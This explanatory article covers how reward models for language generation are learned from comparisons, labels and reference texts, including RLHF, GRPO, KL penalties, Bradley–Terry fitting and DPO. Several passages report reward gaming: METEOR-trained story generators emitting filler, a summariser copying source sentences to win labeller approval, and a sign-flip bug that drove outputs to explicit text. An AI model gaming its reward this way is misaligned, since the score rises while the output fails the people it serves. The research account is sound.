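# Learning a reward function for text generation from human judgements, labelled data and example texts

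## Why text generators need a learned reward

Reward learning for text generation is a family of methods for training language models when no known formula or program can adequately score what they write, such as summaries, stories or advice. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word given the words so far, and it writes by drawing one word after another. Reinforcement learning trains the model by having it write, giving the result a score, called the reward, and raising the probability of whatever scored well. To compute the reward, researchers fit a second model, the reward model, which takes a text and returns a number. They fit it to people's judgements of which of two texts is better, to existing labels such as ratings and votes, or to examples of good writing.

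Around 2015, text generators trained with a reward usually used an automatic metric. From 2017, several groups borrowed from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces samples while another learns to tell them from real data. These groups updated the reward model and the generator in turn. A second line of work learned the reward from human preferences. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces the use of this approach on language models to experiments in 2019 and 2020 on continuing and summarising texts, after which it became the standard way to train chat assistants.

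### Writing as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning applies to problems that can be described as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the next state, and a reward. Text generation fits this form easily. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and an action appends one token (a word or piece of a word). The policy, the rule that picks actions, is the language model itself, so "policy" and "generator" mean the same thing.

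Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, give an example in which the starting state is "The color of the sky", the generator adds "is" and then "blue", and the episode ends. A robot has to learn how its movements affect the world, but the effect of a text generator's action is known in advance, because the next state is always the old text plus one token. Only the reward is missing, since the finished sentence doesn't come with a score.

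Other language tasks also lack a ready-made reward. In *Survey on reinforcement learning for language processing*, Uc-Cetina, Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues (2022) map a formal grammar onto a decision process and find that the grammar supplies the states, the starting state and the actions, but the designer has to craft the reward.

### Likelihood training and exposure bias

The usual way round the missing reward is to do without one. In likelihood training, the developer collects reference texts, examples of the wanted output, and adjusts the generator to give their words high probability. For a reference text w₁, …, w_T the loss is

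L = −Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁),

so each word counts separately, given the correct words before it. Supervised fine-tuning is this procedure applied to a language model that has already learned from a large general corpus. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Text Generation*, point out that it amounts to reinforcement learning on somebody else's texts with the reward fixed at 1 for every word.

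Likelihood training is stable and converges quickly, but the generator always continues correct text during training, while in use it continues its own output, including any mistakes. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) named this mismatch exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) describes the same mechanism in today's models, where training uses the reference word as the next input however wrong the model's prediction was. The generator therefore gets no practice at continuing a text that already contains mistakes.

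Researchers disagree about how much damage this does. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) treats likelihood training as behaviour cloning, the imitation-learning method that copies an expert's action in each state the expert visited. If the average error per token is ε on correct histories and the text is T tokens long, the total error in free generation lies between Tε and T²ε. The lower bound applies if mistakes don't affect later tokens, and the upper bound applies if each mistake spoils everything after it.

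In an experiment to measure how much error accumulates in practice, a small GPT-2 model continued 20,000 openings of 50 tokens each, up to a length of 512. A second GPT-2, fine-tuned on the same corpus, stood in for the perfect writer. Accumulated error grew almost quadratically with length. It exceeded the level expected if mistakes had no effect on later text by about 61% when the model always took the likeliest token, and by 39% when it sampled. Errors therefore did accumulate, but far less than in the worst case, which at this length would be several hundred times that level. The stand-in is also a fallible model, and it may be least reliable on the odd texts that matter here.

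A cruder, long-standing argument assumes that each token has an independent chance e of error, so a text of n tokens is correct with probability (1−e)ⁿ. At a 1% error rate, a 500-token answer would be correct less than once in a hundred tries. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that the independence assumption fails for modern models, which can reread their own output and recover from small errors.

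Newer measurements have not settled the matter. In *Backtracking When It Strays*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on a stronger model's reasoning. They then compared the trained model's next-token predictions after its own text with its predictions after the stronger model's text. The predictions differed more as the reasoning grew longer, which fits the theory. However, some of this difference would appear in any model, because different openings call for different continuations.

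Likelihood training has another limit that does not depend on how fast errors accumulate. Its loss raises the probability of reference words one at a time, but has no term for the quality of the generator's own texts, which people judge as a whole.

An early fix, scheduled sampling, mixed the generator's own words into the training histories but kept the reference text as the target. Ranzato and colleagues show that once the generator departs from the reference, the next reference word may be the wrong target. Suppose the reference reads "I took a long walk" and the generator has written "I took a walk". The fifth reference word is "walk", so training pushes the generator to write "walk" a second time.

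In imitation learning, the remedy is to ask the expert for the right action in the states that the learner actually reaches. Sun and van der Schaar give an error bound for this approach that grows with T rather than T². For text, an expert would have to be available to continue every half-finished draft, which is much more demanding than scoring finished drafts.

### Training against a score

Suppose some function R gives each finished text y a number. Training should raise the average score, J = Σ_y p(y)·R(y), where p(y) is the probability that the generator writes y. Nobody can sum over all possible texts, but the slope of J with respect to the model's parameters can be rearranged, using the identity ∇p = p·∇log p, into an average over texts that the generator itself produces:

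∇J = average of R(y)·∇log p(y), for y drawn from the generator.

REINFORCE is the simplest implementation of the policy gradient. The training program samples a text from the generator, scores it, works out which change in the parameters would make that text more probable, and adjusts them in that direction by an amount proportional to the score. The scoring function can be a black box because the calculation never differentiates it. Training the generator on its own texts also removes exposure bias.

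The raw method is very noisy. If every text scores between 7 and 9, each update strongly pushes up the probability of the sampled text, and only the small differences between pushes distinguish better texts from worse ones. Subtracting a baseline from each score, such as the average score for that prompt, removes most of the common push and leaves the expected gradient unchanged. For years the standard algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains an additional network, often about as large as the generator, to estimate the baseline at each token.

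Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops that network. For each prompt the generator writes a group of G answers with scores r₁, …, r_G, and each answer receives an advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

If a model gives four answers to a maths question, one right (score 1) and three wrong (score 0), the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives +1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. The update then raises the probability of every token in the right answer and lowers that of every token in the wrong ones, with a clipping rule that limits how far a single update can go. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which presented the reasoning model that made the method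 widely known, used 16.

Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive GRPO from the policy gradient and identify two consequences. The first is that every token in an answer gets the same credit, so the decisive step in an argument is reinforced or discouraged exactly as much as the filler around it. The second is that when all the answers in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. With a right-or-wrong score, this happens on any question that is too easy or too hard. A learned reward that returns a decimal number will seldom produce exact ties, but dividing by the group's standard deviation then magnifies tiny differences in score, some of which will be noise in the reward model.

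Training on a reward does not work if the generator starts out writing at random, because it would almost never produce a sentence worth rewarding. Ranzato and colleagues put the number of possible outputs at Wᵀ, where the vocabulary size W is 10,000 or more and the sentence length T is 10 to 30 words. They therefore began with a likelihood-trained model and moved gradually to the reward. Starting from a trained language model is still normal practice.

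### What happens when the score is a hand-written metric

Ranzato and colleagues used existing evaluation metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, as rewards. BLEU measures how many short word sequences in the output also occur in a reference text, and ROUGE measures how much of the reference appears in the output. Their method beat likelihood-trained baselines on summarisation, translation and image captioning, tasks where a good output shares many words with a reference.

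The approach failed at storytelling. In *No Metrics Are Perfect*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018) built a system that writes a short story about five photographs. They trained it first by likelihood, then with one of four metrics as the reward: BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR (a looser word-matching score) or CIDEr (which measures similarity to the majority of the references). They then scored each resulting system on all four.

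| Reward used in training | BLEU-4 | METEOR | ROUGE-L | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (likelihood only) | 13.7 | 34.8 | 29.7 | 8.7 |
| BLEU | 13.9 | 34.6 | 29.0 | 8.9 |
| METEOR | 6.8 | 40.2 | 30.0 | 1.2 |
| ROUGE-L | 0 | 27.0 | 33.8 | 0 |
| CIDEr | 13.8 | 34.9 | 29.7 | 8.1 |

Training on METEOR led to reward gaming, in which the score rises while the text gets worse. The system reached 40.2 on METEOR, well above anything else in the study, but one of its stories begins "We had a great time to have a lot of the" and later reads "The and it were to be the". Strings of common function words match something in almost any reference, so training reinforced them. The ROUGE-trained system produced a different string of filler for the same reason.

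BLEU and CIDEr had the opposite problem. They gave many sensible stories scores near zero, because two people looking at the same photographs write different stories, and a good third story may share no four-word sequence with either. One coherent story about a restaurant meal scored zero on BLEU-3 against a reference that also praised the food. With so many scores near zero, the generator had almost nothing to learn from. Wang and colleagues also showed crowd workers a human story beside a machine's and asked which was human. The workers picked the machine's story 22.4% of the time for the likelihood-trained system, 23.4% after BLEU training and 13.8% after CIDEr training. *No Metrics Are Perfect* instead learns the reward from the human stories, alternating between training the reward function and training the generator.

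A metric can be tolerable for evaluating systems that were not trained on it but terrible as a training target. Overlap with a reference correlates with quality among texts that people or ordinary models write, but optimising for overlap pushes a model towards texts that score well without being good.

Hand-written rewards work when a program can check what matters about the output. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a model rewarded by rules that checked whether its final answer matched the correct one, its code passed the tests and its format was right. The model's accuracy on a set of competition maths problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek left learned rewards out of that stage because it had seen generators game them in long training runs. It did use learned reward models for general requests, where no such check exists. Most writing is of this kind, so it needs a learned reward despite the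 risk of gaming.

### Keeping the generator near its starting point

Any score that is only roughly right needs a brake. The standard one is the KL penalty, a cost for moving the generator's output distribution away from that of a reference model π_ref, usually the generator as it stood before reinforcement learning. For a prompt x, training then maximises

average of r(x,y) under π − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref),

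where KL(π ‖ π_ref), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over the generator's own replies y. It is zero when the two distributions agree. The number β sets the price of departure. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the statistical reason for paying it: the penalty keeps the generator near the kind of text on which the reward model was trained, and where its scores mean something.

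This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof, which *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) sets out for question answering, is short. Substituting π* into the objective turns it into −β·KL(π ‖ π*) + β·log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum comes where the divergence is zero, at π = π*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reads the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior belief and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

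To illustrate the formula, suppose a prompt has three possible replies. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2.

| Reply | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

At β = 1 the unnormalised weights are 0.5·e⁰ = 0.50, 0.3·e¹ ≈ 0.82 and 0.2·e² ≈ 1.48. They sum to 2.79, and dividing by that sum gives the fourth column. The unchanged generator has an objective of 0.70. Always writing C gives a reward of 2 but a penalty of 1.61, for a net 0.39. The mixture in the table scores 1.03. Halving β halves the penalty for any given departure from the original generator, and most of the probability moves to C.

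Rewards affect the odds between two replies only through their difference, so adding ten points to every reply to a prompt changes nothing. If the reward model overrates a reply by δ, the odds of that reply rise by a factor of exp(δ/β). For example, if C is no better than A and its score of 2 is an error, the error multiplies the odds of C against A by about 7 at β = 1 and by about 55 at β = 0.5. A weaker penalty therefore increases both the benefit of a good reward model and the harm from a bad one.

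Real training only approximates this optimum, since no one can list every reply to a prompt. The reference model may also change during training. *DeepSeek-R1* replaced it with the latest generator every 400 steps, and each replacement lets the generator drift further from where it began. DeepSeek set the penalty coefficient at 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and at 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*. These figures are not directly comparable with the β in the example, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group.

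### Choosing what to learn the reward from

The objective is the same wherever r comes from. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) makes this point about human preferences and verifiers (programs that check an answer), which differ only in the source of the reward. Anyone training a generator for a task without a verifier must therefore choose data to take its place, and the realistic options are comparisons, existing labels and reference texts.

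Comparisons are judgements that one of two texts for the same prompt is better. Sun and van der Schaar argue that people are often better at choosing between two answers than at writing one, and that asking users for ideal answers at scale is prohibitively expensive. A generator trained on comparisons can therefore come to write better than its annotators. This training requires new annotation, preferably on texts like those the generator now produces, and each judgement records only which text was better, not why or by how much. Developers increasingly use a model to judge instead. The 66,000 pairs behind the helpfulness reward in *DeepSeek-R1* came from another DeepSeek model, which judged each pair four times with the order of the answers shuffled. Using a model is cheaper, but the reward then reflects that model's preferences.

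A label, such as a star rating, an upvote or a moderator's flag, applies to one text at a time. DeepSeek trained its safety reward model to tell safe replies from unsafe ones, using 106,000 prompts with labelled replies. DeepSeek assembled that dataset for the purpose, but many platforms already hold large numbers of similar labels, which need little work beyond cleaning. Unlike comparisons, labels can teach a reward model an absolute standard. But these existing labels were collected for other reasons. Votes, for example, record what a particular audience liked on a particular day, and a reward model fitted to them will learn those preferences.

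Reference texts are the most expensive data to commission, but they are often the cheapest to find because archives are full of finished reports, answers and stories. Each one carries far more detail than a vote or a comparison. However, a reward has to separate good answers from bad ones, and a collection of reference texts contains only good ones. The generator's own attempts have to serve as the bad examples, and these go out of date as the generator improves. A team with a few thousand expert answers and no annotation budget can fine-tune on them directly, and should probably do that first. Learning a reward from them as well requires sampling from the generator throughout training, and usually updating the reward model throughout too.

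## Fitting a reward to human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual name for learning a reward from comparisons and then training a generator on it. People normally compare answers from the generator itself, after it has had supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI used RLHF to build InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model that follows instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that labellers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the plain 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

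### Collecting the comparisons

The developer first has to decide which texts to show people. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) drew pairs of Reddit post summaries from the current generator, its starting model, several baselines and the original posters. Ouyang and colleagues instead gave each labeller between four and nine answers to rank. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so a labeller who ranks nine answers produces 36 comparisons after reading the prompt only once. But the same answers recur across those pairs. When the team shuffled the pairs into the dataset as independent examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they put all the pairs from one prompt into the same update.

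Stiennon and colleagues gave labellers a list of the qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. They set no fixed rule for trading one quality against another. Before reading the post, labellers wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities that someone who already knew the story would miss. They then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and dismissed the weakest labellers.

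Annotation forms differ in whether they allow a tie. *Command A* (2025), a report on a commercial language model, describes an evaluation form with five options, from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, with a tie in the middle. The answers appear in random order because people may favour an answer for its position. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) allowed no ties so that annotators would look harder for differences. Their annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, but this may be because stronger models wrote more of the second answers.

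Even careful labellers often disagree. Pairs of labellers agreed about 72% of the time in Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit project and 73% in the InstructGPT project, where guessing would give 50%. Carelessness can't explain much of this, because the Reddit researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time. Taking the majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the researchers usually paid for one label per pair and spent the money on more pairs.

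Another option is to discard the disputed pairs. Wang and colleagues had three to five people judge most pairs, kept the three closest judgements, and dropped pairs where those three were far apart or averaged out to no preference. Agreement rose from 0.489 to 0.878 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of that rise is automatic, since the filtering removes disagreements. In the Reddit project, leaving out low-confidence labels or less reliable workers did not help and generally made the reward model less accurate.

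*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each annotator's judgements varied between questions on the same theme. Most annotators were more consistent than chance, but inconsistency varied smoothly from person to person, so there was no small, distinct group of bad annotators to remove.

### Comparisons or ratings

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, first asked labellers to rate texts from 1 to 10, but gave this up. Two good labellers would often use the scale differently. When most scores were 7 or 8, a lazy labeller could pass quality control by always answering 7 or 8. Labellers' standards also drifted during training as they got used to the generator's changing output.

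*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgements, found that experts used the same five-point scale differently. One expert's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of ratings at the extremes ranged from 10% to 81% across experts. Experts agreed somewhat more when they made comparisons. Each expert's ranking correlated with the consensus at 0.78 to 0.92 under comparisons and 0.71 to 0.87 under ratings. Comparisons also capture finer distinctions. When two answers in the HelpSteer2 dataset had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

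Comparisons do not record how much better one answer is than another, however, and they can contradict ratings of the same answers. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) collected examples in which annotators who rated answers one at a time explained what was good about each, while annotators who ranked them looked for differences and might reject an answer for being "a bit unnatural". People apply somewhat different standards in the two tasks, so noise alone does not explain the disagreement.

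Both formats have another weakness when they ask for one overall verdict. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) tested how well ten types of error predicted people's overall scores. Refusing to answer had the most weight, while factual errors and inconsistencies had much less. A reward model fitted to such verdicts will learn the same weighting, even if the developer disagrees with it.

Wang and colleagues ran the fairest test of ratings against comparisons by collecting both for the same answers. They trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on each kind of data and scored them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model ranks the better of two answers first.

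| What the reward model learned from | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, direction only | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |
| Written justification, then a verdict | 88.1 |
| Verdict alone, written as text | 90.0 |

Ratings and weighted comparisons performed about equally well, and using both worked slightly better. These results come from one base model and one benchmark, with annotators who were supervised unusually closely. With good data, the choice of format probably matters less than people who argue about it suggest.

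### The Bradley–Terry model

A reward model has to turn choices into numbers. The standard way is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every answer to a prompt has a hidden score r, and that the odds of a person choosing answer A over answer B are e^(r_A) to e^(r_B). As a probability, this is

P(A over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))) = σ(r_A − r_B).

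The second step divides the numerator and denominator by e^(r_A). σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

Nobody can observe r directly, so the developer lets a neural network compute it and looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. If y_w is the chosen answer to prompt x and y_l the rejected one, each choice has probability σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), and the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Reversing the sign and averaging over N comparisons gives a loss to minimise:

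L = −(1/N) Σ log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)).

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen answer 1.2 and the rejected answer 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted probability of the labeller's choice is 1/(1 + e^(−0.8)) = 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If the labeller had chosen the other answer, the predicted probability would have been 0.31 and the loss 1.17. The update would also have been more than twice as strong, because the slope of the loss with respect to the gap has size 1 minus the predicted probability, which would have been 0.69 instead of 0.31.

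Adding 10 to both scores gives 11.2 and 10.4. The gap is still 0.8, so the probability, the loss and the update stay the same. The added constant can differ from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that two rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt predict the same choices. So a score of 3 for a poem and 1 for a tax answer does not mean the poem is better, since no labeller compared them.

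Developers therefore fix the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with answers written by their labellers. Ziegler and colleagues also rescaled the scores to a variance of 1. Rescaling does change training, because halving every score has the same effect as doubling the weight of the KL penalty. A known scale also matters when the developer adds other rewards by hand. Ziegler and colleagues gave a fixed score of −1 to any continuation that lacked a full stop in the right place, which works as a penalty only if ordinary scores are usually above −1.

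Under this formula, the gap between two answers' scores depends on how reliably people choose one over the other, not on how strongly they prefer it. If 95% of people find one answer slightly clearer than another, the fitted gap is about 2.9, but if 69% find one answer far more useful, it is 0.8. Training on these scores will therefore push harder for the slight improvement. The model also puts all answers to a prompt on a single scale, so if two groups of labellers have opposite tastes, it fits an average that may suit neither.

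### Copied sentences and a flipped sign

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues applied the whole procedure to GPT-2, a 774-million-parameter language model. Labellers saw four outputs at a time and picked the best. The loss extends the Bradley–Terry loss to four options and equals −log(e^(r_chosen) / Σ_i e^(r_i)), where r_i is the reward for output i and the sum covers all four outputs.

The easier tasks were to continue a passage of fiction in a positive or a vividly descriptive way. A majority of three labellers preferred the model trained with 5,000 labels to the original model on 88% of passages for positivity and 86% for descriptiveness. The trained model also beat one trained on an automatic sentiment classifier on 77% of passages. Using 20,000 labels brought no clear gain.

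Summarisation went less well. After training on 60,000 labels, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. It did skip irrelevant openings such as greetings. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, but they preferred the first three sentences of the source to the model's summaries.

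The instructions explain part of this, because the researchers told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and a copied sentence is usually accurate. Out of 30 summaries checked per model on each dataset, the copying model produced 26 accurate ones for Reddit and 29 for news, while a model trained on human summaries produced 8 and 19. The instructions do not explain why labellers also preferred copies to good human summaries. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers checked mainly for copying because it was a fast way to confirm accuracy. The reward model had learned its labellers' preferences well, but these weren't the preferences the researchers wanted. Two of the researchers agreed on the best of four summaries about 61% of the time, while a researcher and a labeller agreed only about 40% of the time. Chance agreement would be 25%.

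One training run went wrong for a different reason: a code change accidentally flipped the sign of the reward. A flipped reward alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the model kept writing natural language while training drove it towards the lowest scores. The instructions told labellers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it had finished. They suggested giving labellers a way to stop training, like the cord that Toyota's factory workers can pull to halt the line.

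### Better labels for summaries

Stiennon and colleagues returned to Reddit summaries a year later, using larger models and supervising labellers much more closely, as described above. They collected 64,832 comparisons and used only posts whose human-written summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long, to limit the effect of length.

This time, people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times its size, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons did better still. It also wrote good summaries of news articles, although it was trained only on Reddit posts, about two thirds of which were about relationships.

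Length accounts for some of the improvement. The trained models wrote longer summaries, and correcting for this lowered their preference rate by about 5 percentage points, to roughly 65% for the larger model. The reward model was also biased towards longer summaries. When labellers improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model did so only 62.6% of the time. It was better at detecting changes in meaning. When someone swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the reward model preferred the original 97.2% of the time.

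The experiment does not show that comparisons are a better use of labellers' time than written examples. The imitation model learned from summaries Reddit users had already written, while the comparisons took trained labellers thousands of hours. Stiennon and colleagues say they could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality human summaries as a control. Training the larger model with reinforcement learning also took about 320 GPU-days, and optimising a generator too far against the fixed reward model eventually made the summaries worse.

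### Labelling once or in rounds

The KL penalty limits how far the generator drifts from the texts that labellers saw, but does not prevent drift entirely. The developer can collect labels once and accept the remaining drift, or keep collecting comparisons on the generator's latest outputs and refitting the reward model.

Ziegler and colleagues compared collecting labels throughout training with collecting them in a single round. In the continuous version, they refitted the reward model 19 times after the initial fit. With 60,000 labels in each version, labellers preferred the continuous version's summaries on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. There was no difference on the fiction tasks. The summarisation results are noisy, however, since on Reddit labellers preferred a model trained on 30,000 labels to the continuous version trained on 60,000.

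Continuous labelling was also hard to run. A bug in any part stopped everything, and by the time the system identified a bad labeller, that person's data might already be in the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues recommended working in batches: collect labels, fit the reward model, train the generator against a frozen copy, then label the generator's new outputs and repeat. Stiennon and colleagues worked roughly this way and retrained on all the labels collected so far. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar process in commercial practice, which developers keep repeating with updated comparisons and reward models.

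The strongest recent case for frequent updates comes from Google DeepMind. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model in several ways:

- offline, collecting all the choices on the original model's outputs before fitting anything;
- periodically, retraining both models from scratch after every 25,600 new choices;
- online, adjusting the reward model and the generator slightly after every 64 choices;
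- online with exploration, which also estimates where the reward model is uncertain and uses this to select the responses.

The last method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline training with 200,000. The paper's larger figure, a thousandfold reduction at a million choices, is an extrapolation. Fresh labels explain only part of the gain, since the method also depends on the uncertainty estimate and a small constant added to every reward signal. Without that constant, performance collapsed after a certain amount of online training.

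A larger reward model, trained on real human feedback, simulated the human choices in this experiment. It sampled them from the same Bradley–Terry formula that the learner was fitting, and it also judged the final results. The tenfold saving therefore measures how quickly a generator can learn the preferences of a single simulated rater with fixed standards. Human labellers disagree with each other and their standards drift, and continuous labelling makes their work harder to check, which was the problem Ziegler and colleagues had.

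### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the same comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the best generator under a KL penalty, π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z(x). Rafailov and colleagues take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x,y) = β·log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β·log Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels. Putting the remaining term into the Bradley–Terry loss, with the generator π in place of π*, gives

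L = −log σ( β·log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β·log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

Every quantity here is a probability that the generator or its frozen starting copy can compute, so training becomes ordinary supervised learning on pairs of answers, with no sampling. The loss raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, and the updates are largest where the generator's implied ranking is most wrong.

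At the start the two models are identical, so the implied gap is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. To reach the gap of 0.8 from the earlier example with β = 0.1, the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one have to grow by a factor of e⁸, about 3,000. For a 400-token answer, raising the probability of each token by just 2% is nearly enough.

Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat PPO-based training on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue with models of up to 6 billion parameters. They also proved that, under mild assumptions, the generator's probabilities can represent any Bradley–Terry reward, up to a constant for each prompt. DPO therefore loses no generality in theory, but it has two drawbacks in practice.

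DPO learns only from the labelled pairs, whereas a separate reward model can score whatever the generator writes next, including answers to prompts that no labeller has seen. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 such prompts. A developer can rerun DPO on fresh comparisons, but each round needs new labels from people or from another model. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the generator directly from a stream of choices, with no reward model. This did somewhat better than their offline baseline, but not nearly as well as their online method.

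The other drawback is that the reward implied by a DPO-trained generator is usually less accurate on new text than a separate reward model. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found this consistently in models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) investigated the reason.

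They first ruled out a popular explanation, that the generator has the harder job because it must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They trained a model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. Its implied reward picked the valid route 99.3% of the time on new graphs, though the model could not produce a single valid route. They argue instead that the implied reward depends heavily on the exact words of an answer. Raising the score of one answer may leave the score of a paraphrase unchanged, or even lower it. A separate reward model works from an internal representation in which paraphrases lie close together. In tests on six language models, the implied reward did worse than a separate reward model when the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers, but as well or better when the subject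 changed to maths or code.

DPO is still a sensible first choice for a team with a fixed set of comparisons and little computing power, but a team that wants to filter outputs or keep training on new prompts has good reason to fit a separate reward model.

### How developers build reward models now

Developers still use the original design. They take a trained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next token with a scalar head, a single layer that turns the model's internal representation of the whole answer into one number. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) uses two reward models fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss, one to clinical psychologists' preferences between counselling replies and the other to readers' preferences between stories. It trains the generator with GRPO, using 16 responses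 to each of 32 prompts at every step.

A generative reward model keeps the layer that predicts words and gives its judgement in text. In the simplest version, the developer asks the model whether an answer is good and uses the probability of the word "Yes" as the reward. Other versions write a critique first, in the hope that reasoning will improve the verdict. In the HelpSteer2 experiment, models that learned to write a justification before choosing did worse, scoring 88.1 against 90.0 for models that wrote only the verdict (see the table). Both scored lower than the scalar heads. The models that wrote justifications had learned by imitating the annotators' explanations, so a judge trained another way might still benefit from a critique.

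Some generative judges compare answers instead of scoring them one at a time. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which trains AI agents not to leak personal information, either shows the judge people's annotations on earlier answers to the same prompt or trains the judge on them. The judge scores every pair of new answers from −2 to +2, in both orders to cancel any position bias, and an answer's reward is its average margin over the others. Sixteen answers form 120 pairs and need 240 judgements, while a scalar head needs 16. *RewardAnything* (2025) objects to pairwise scoring in general because the number of judgements grows quickly with the number of answers.

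Rubrics avoid most of that cost by breaking quality into separate questions. For each prompt, a person or a model writes a list of criteria, and a judge decides whether the answer meets each one. In *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) the judge also writes a reason for each decision, and the score is a weighted average,

s = Σ w_k·a_k / Σ w_k,

where a_k is 1 if the answer meets criterion k and 0 if not, and w_k is the weight of that criterion. An answer that meets the first and third of three criteria with weights 3, 2 and 1 scores 4/6, or 0.67. A developer can see why an answer scored badly, which a scalar head does not reveal.

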